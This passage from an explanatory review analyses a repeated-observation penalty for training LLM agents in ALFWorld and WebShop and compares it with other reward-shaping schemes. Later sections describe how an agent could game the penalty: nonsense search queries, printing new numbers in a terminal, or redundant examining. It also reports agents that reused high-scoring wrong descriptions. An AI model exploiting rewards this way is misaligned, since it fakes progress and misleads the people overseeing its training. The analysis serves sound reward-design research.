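| Repeated observations | 59.3% | 37.0% | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Episodes in which the agent found the target object | 76.6% | 87.5% | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Commands that were possible | 68.0% | 82.4% | 67.8% | 81.9% |
| Completed tasks | 39.1% | 57.8% | 34.4% | 52.3% |

Without the penalty, almost a third of the agent's commands were impossible, even though the prompt listed the possible ones. In one unseen game, both agents picked up the mug they had to cool. The unpenalised agent then kept trying to go to the sink where it was already standing, and 31 of its 50 steps returned "Nothing happens." The penalised agent took the mug to the fridge and finished in eight steps.

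The agents differed in behaviour before they differed in success rate. Around the fiftieth training step, the penalised agent repeated 51.5% of its observations in training and the other agent 66.1%, but both completed about 21% of their tasks. By the hundredth step, the penalised agent completed 49.3% and the other agent 41.9%. The penalty probably helped by giving the agent something to learn from while successes were rare. Failed attempts all earn a task reward of 0, but with the penalty, an attempt with ten repeats scores higher than one with forty.

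However, Dupty and colleagues trained each version only once, so part of the difference could be chance.

A penalty of one tenth of the success reward made training unstable, and a penalty of one hundredth did no better than no penalty. At one tenth, an agent stuck for a whole episode can lose almost five times what it would earn by succeeding.

### Results after full training

After 300 training steps, the penalised agent completed 94.0% of tasks in ALFWorld and 78.3% in WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products where the agent must find and buy an item that matches a written request.

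For comparison, the paper quotes 86.7% and 65.0% for GiGPO, a training method that compares several attempts at the same task, as well as the actions taken from the same state in those attempts. But those figures come from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), which reports only 150 training iterations, half as many. The environment may also differ. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) found incomplete observations and other faults in the default version of ALFWorld, and reran earlier methods in a corrected version.

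Dupty and colleagues therefore trained a GiGPO agent themselves, without the penalty, and gave both agents the same 128 episodes. In seen scenes, the penalised agent completed 95.3% of episodes and the GiGPO agent 89.1%. In unseen scenes, the penalised agent's rate dropped slightly to 94.5%, and the GiGPO agent's dropped to 82.8%. The agents also differ in training method, so this comparison can't show how much the penalty contributed.

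It is less clear that the penalty teaches an agent which commands are possible. In seen scenes, 97.4% of the penalised agent's commands were possible, compared with 98.0% for the GiGPO agent. The penalised agent repeated the exact command that had failed 10 times, compared with 19 for the GiGPO agent. In unseen scenes, however, it followed a failure with a possible command only 64.6% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the GiGPO agent. Dupty and colleagues conclude that the penalised agent's advantage in seen scenes comes from avoiding repeated failures rather than first failures.

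### Useful steps that cost reward

If an agent's first command fails and it repeats the failure until the limit of 50 steps, 49 of its observations are repeats. The penalties for these repeats total 1.225 times the reward for success. The agent cannot avoid them by giving up, because an ALFWorld episode ends only with success or at the step limit. An agent that completes the task after as many as 39 repeats still earns a positive total reward.

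Some repeats are part of a good plan. In an example from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, the agent has to heat an egg and put it on a countertop. It looks at countertop 1, finds an egg on countertop 2, heats it and goes back to countertop 1 to put it down. The description of countertop 1 is the same as on the first visit, so the agent would incur a penalty of 2.5% of the success reward for returning. Going back to countertop 2 would incur no penalty, because the egg's absence changes the description. Putting the egg on either countertop completes the task, so the penalty creates a preference unrelated to the task.

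The agent may also lack the information to predict which steps will be penalized. The program stores the whole episode, but Dupty and colleagues built their experiments on the GiGPO software, which by default includes only the last two observations and actions in the prompt. If they kept this setting, an agent that had opened a drawer ten steps earlier would have no record of it. It could still avoid many repeats by learning to search in a fixed order, such as always going from drawer 3 to drawer 4.

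In WebShop, the penalty hardly reduced repetition. The share of steps that repeated an action or an observation fell from 43.25% with GiGPO to 40.83% with the penalty, while in ALFWorld it fell from 45.31% to 11.53%. A shopping example in the GiGPO paper suggests why. The agent searches, opens a product, clicks on a colour, clicks on a size and buys. In the printed transcript, the page text after the colour and size clicks is the same as before, except for one missing size. If the shop's actual text doesn't change, two of the five steps in a perfect purchase, or 40%, are repeats.

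The penalties for these clicks total 5% of the success reward. Skipping the clicks would usually mean buying the wrong version of the product, so the penalty shouldn't change the agent's choice. But unlike in ALFWorld, the agent can end the episode at any time by buying something. Suppose the shirt on its screen might be the wrong one. Returning to the results page, which the agent has already seen, brings a penalty of 2.5% of the success reward, so searching further is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points. Episodes were slightly shorter with the penalty, at 5.18 steps instead of 5.53, but the success rate was high, so hasty purchases can't have been a serious problem.

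### Wandering without repeating

The penalised agent also fails differently, by exploring until the steps run out instead of looping. In seen scenes, repeats made up 27% of the observations in its failed episodes, compared with 72% for the GiGPO agent.

An agent can do this for a whole episode without losing any reward. The kitchen in the egg example has 36 places to visit. The fridge and the microwave are closed, so opening them gives two more new observations. If twelve of the 22 cabinets and drawers are also closed, the agent can spend all 50 steps walking around and opening things without reading the same text twice. Completing the task still earns much more than the 0 this earns, but the penalty gives the agent no incentive to switch from searching to using what it finds. *ARLArena* (2026) describes this pattern in failed ALFWorld episodes, where agents often walk for long stretches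 and rarely try to handle objects.

### When new text is easy to produce

Dupty and colleagues argue that an agent can avoid the penalty only by reaching a different state, because it controls its actions and not the text of the observations. This is true under their definition of state, the list of texts the agent has read, but not if "state" means the state of the household. The inventory command, for instance, can produce a new text without changing anything in the household. This is an advantage when the agent needs the information. A no-effect penalty that compared game states would penalize the agent for reading the sign in front of the two doors, while this rule does not penalize the first reading.

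An agent can also be penalized for a step that reaches a different state, if the observation repeats. An agent holding a hot egg at countertop 1 is in a different situation from one that has just started looking for an egg, but both read the same description.

Small differences in wording also affect the penalty. In the logs in *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026), going to a desk and examining it return the same text, so examining the desk on arrival would count as a repeat. In the GiGPO software, the arrival text begins with "You arrive at". If examining returns the same list without those words, the first examination counts as new even though the agent learns nothing from it. The penalised agent examined things 47 times in the 128 seen episodes, and the GiGPO agent 9 times. Dupty and colleagues count this as better information gathering, but some of it may be a harmless way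 of obtaining new text.

WebShop gives the agent more influence over the text, because the agent writes its own search queries. It could avoid the penalty by entering a series of nonsense queries that return different products. Whether clicking an option is penalized also depends on the software. An example in ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.common.workflows.envs.webshop.webshop_workflow* shows the response "You have clicked bright citrus." after such a click. In that version, the same necessary click would therefore not be penalized, and clicking through every colour in turn might not be either.

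An agent in a computer terminal can completely control the text it observes. It can avoid the penalty by printing the number 1, then 2, then 3, because each output is a new observation. If each reply includes the time, even repeating the same failed command avoids the penalty. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns of a related problem, in which a model rewarded for unusual wording in its own output can collect the reward by writing incoherent text.

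For environments with free-form text, Dupty and colleagues suggest measuring how similar two observations are in meaning instead of requiring an exact match. A failure message would then count as repeated even if its timestamp had changed, but the designer would have to choose a similarity threshold. Two product pages that differ only in the product's size might count as the same, even though the size determines whether the purchase is correct.

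### Penalties in other language-model agents

Most other methods penalise invalid actions without checking whether the agent has seen the result before. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* and *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* both subtract 0.1 for an invalid action and give 10 for success. *MAGE* (2026) subtracts 0.5, with 10 for success and −10 for failure. *GTR* (2025), which trains an agent that sees ALFWorld as pictures, gives 50 for completing the task and 1 for each sub-goal, and subtracts 1 for an illegal action. Illegal actions never change the state there, so the penalty applies only to actions without effect.

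*From History to State* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an explicit no-effect penalty. In ALFWorld, its agent receives a reward of 3 for success and penalties of 0.3 for an invalid action, 0.2 for an action with no effect, 0.2 for repeating actions without progress and 0.1 for revisiting a place. The table compares these penalties.

| Source | What costs reward | Number of penalties that cancel one success |
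|---|---|---|
| *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* | Invalid action | 100 |
| *GTR* | Illegal action | 50 |
| Dupty and colleagues | Repeated observation | 40 |
| *MAGE* | Invalid action | 20 |
| Xie and colleagues | Action with no effect | 15 |

The penalty in the first row is a hundredth of the success reward. Dupty and colleagues tried the same proportion for repeated observations, and it made no difference. But these proportions aren't directly comparable across methods, because a penalty also has more effect the more often it applies.

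Xie and colleagues tested their shaped reward in WebShop with an eight-billion-parameter model. The agent succeeded in 76.8% of tasks with the full reward and in 72.2% with the task's own reward alone. The shaped reward included penalties for errors, bonuses for progress and a small penalty per step, and removing any one of these lowered the success rate. The prompt also included a record of the agent's progress, such as which options it had already chosen, so the agent had less need to remember earlier pages.

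The rules behind such a reward need careful design. When a language model wrote both the progress record and the reward rules for WebShop, reinforcement learning raised the success rate only from 61.2% to 65.8%, compared with a rise from 62.2% to 76.8% with the hand-designed record.

*VAGEN* (2025) penalises repetition in agents' descriptions of their surroundings. Its image-viewing agents were rewarded for describing the state correctly, and learned to reuse sentences that had scored well even where they were wrong. The program subtracts 0.1 only if a response is both repetitive and incorrect. A similar condition in ALFWorld could avoid penalising an agent that returns to a countertop with a heated egg, but the program would need a way to identify which returns are useful.

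Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small language models on several tasks, including Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. Every action reduces the reward by 0.1, whether or not it changes anything, and solving the puzzle adds 10. The model loses another 0.1 when its response lacks the required format. Training sometimes collapsed into what they call an "Echo Trap", in which the model gave nearly the same reasoning every time. Before this happened, the rewards for different attempts at the same task often became more alike, which left the model less to learn from.

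They also measured the share of actions that were effective. In Sokoban, 79.2% of actions were effective for their trained half-billion-parameter model, compared with 70.0% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, which had no training on the puzzle. But the small model solved only 20.7% of the puzzles, while GPT-4o solved 27.7%. The agent can push a box but not pull it, so a move that changes the state can also make the puzzle impossible to solve.
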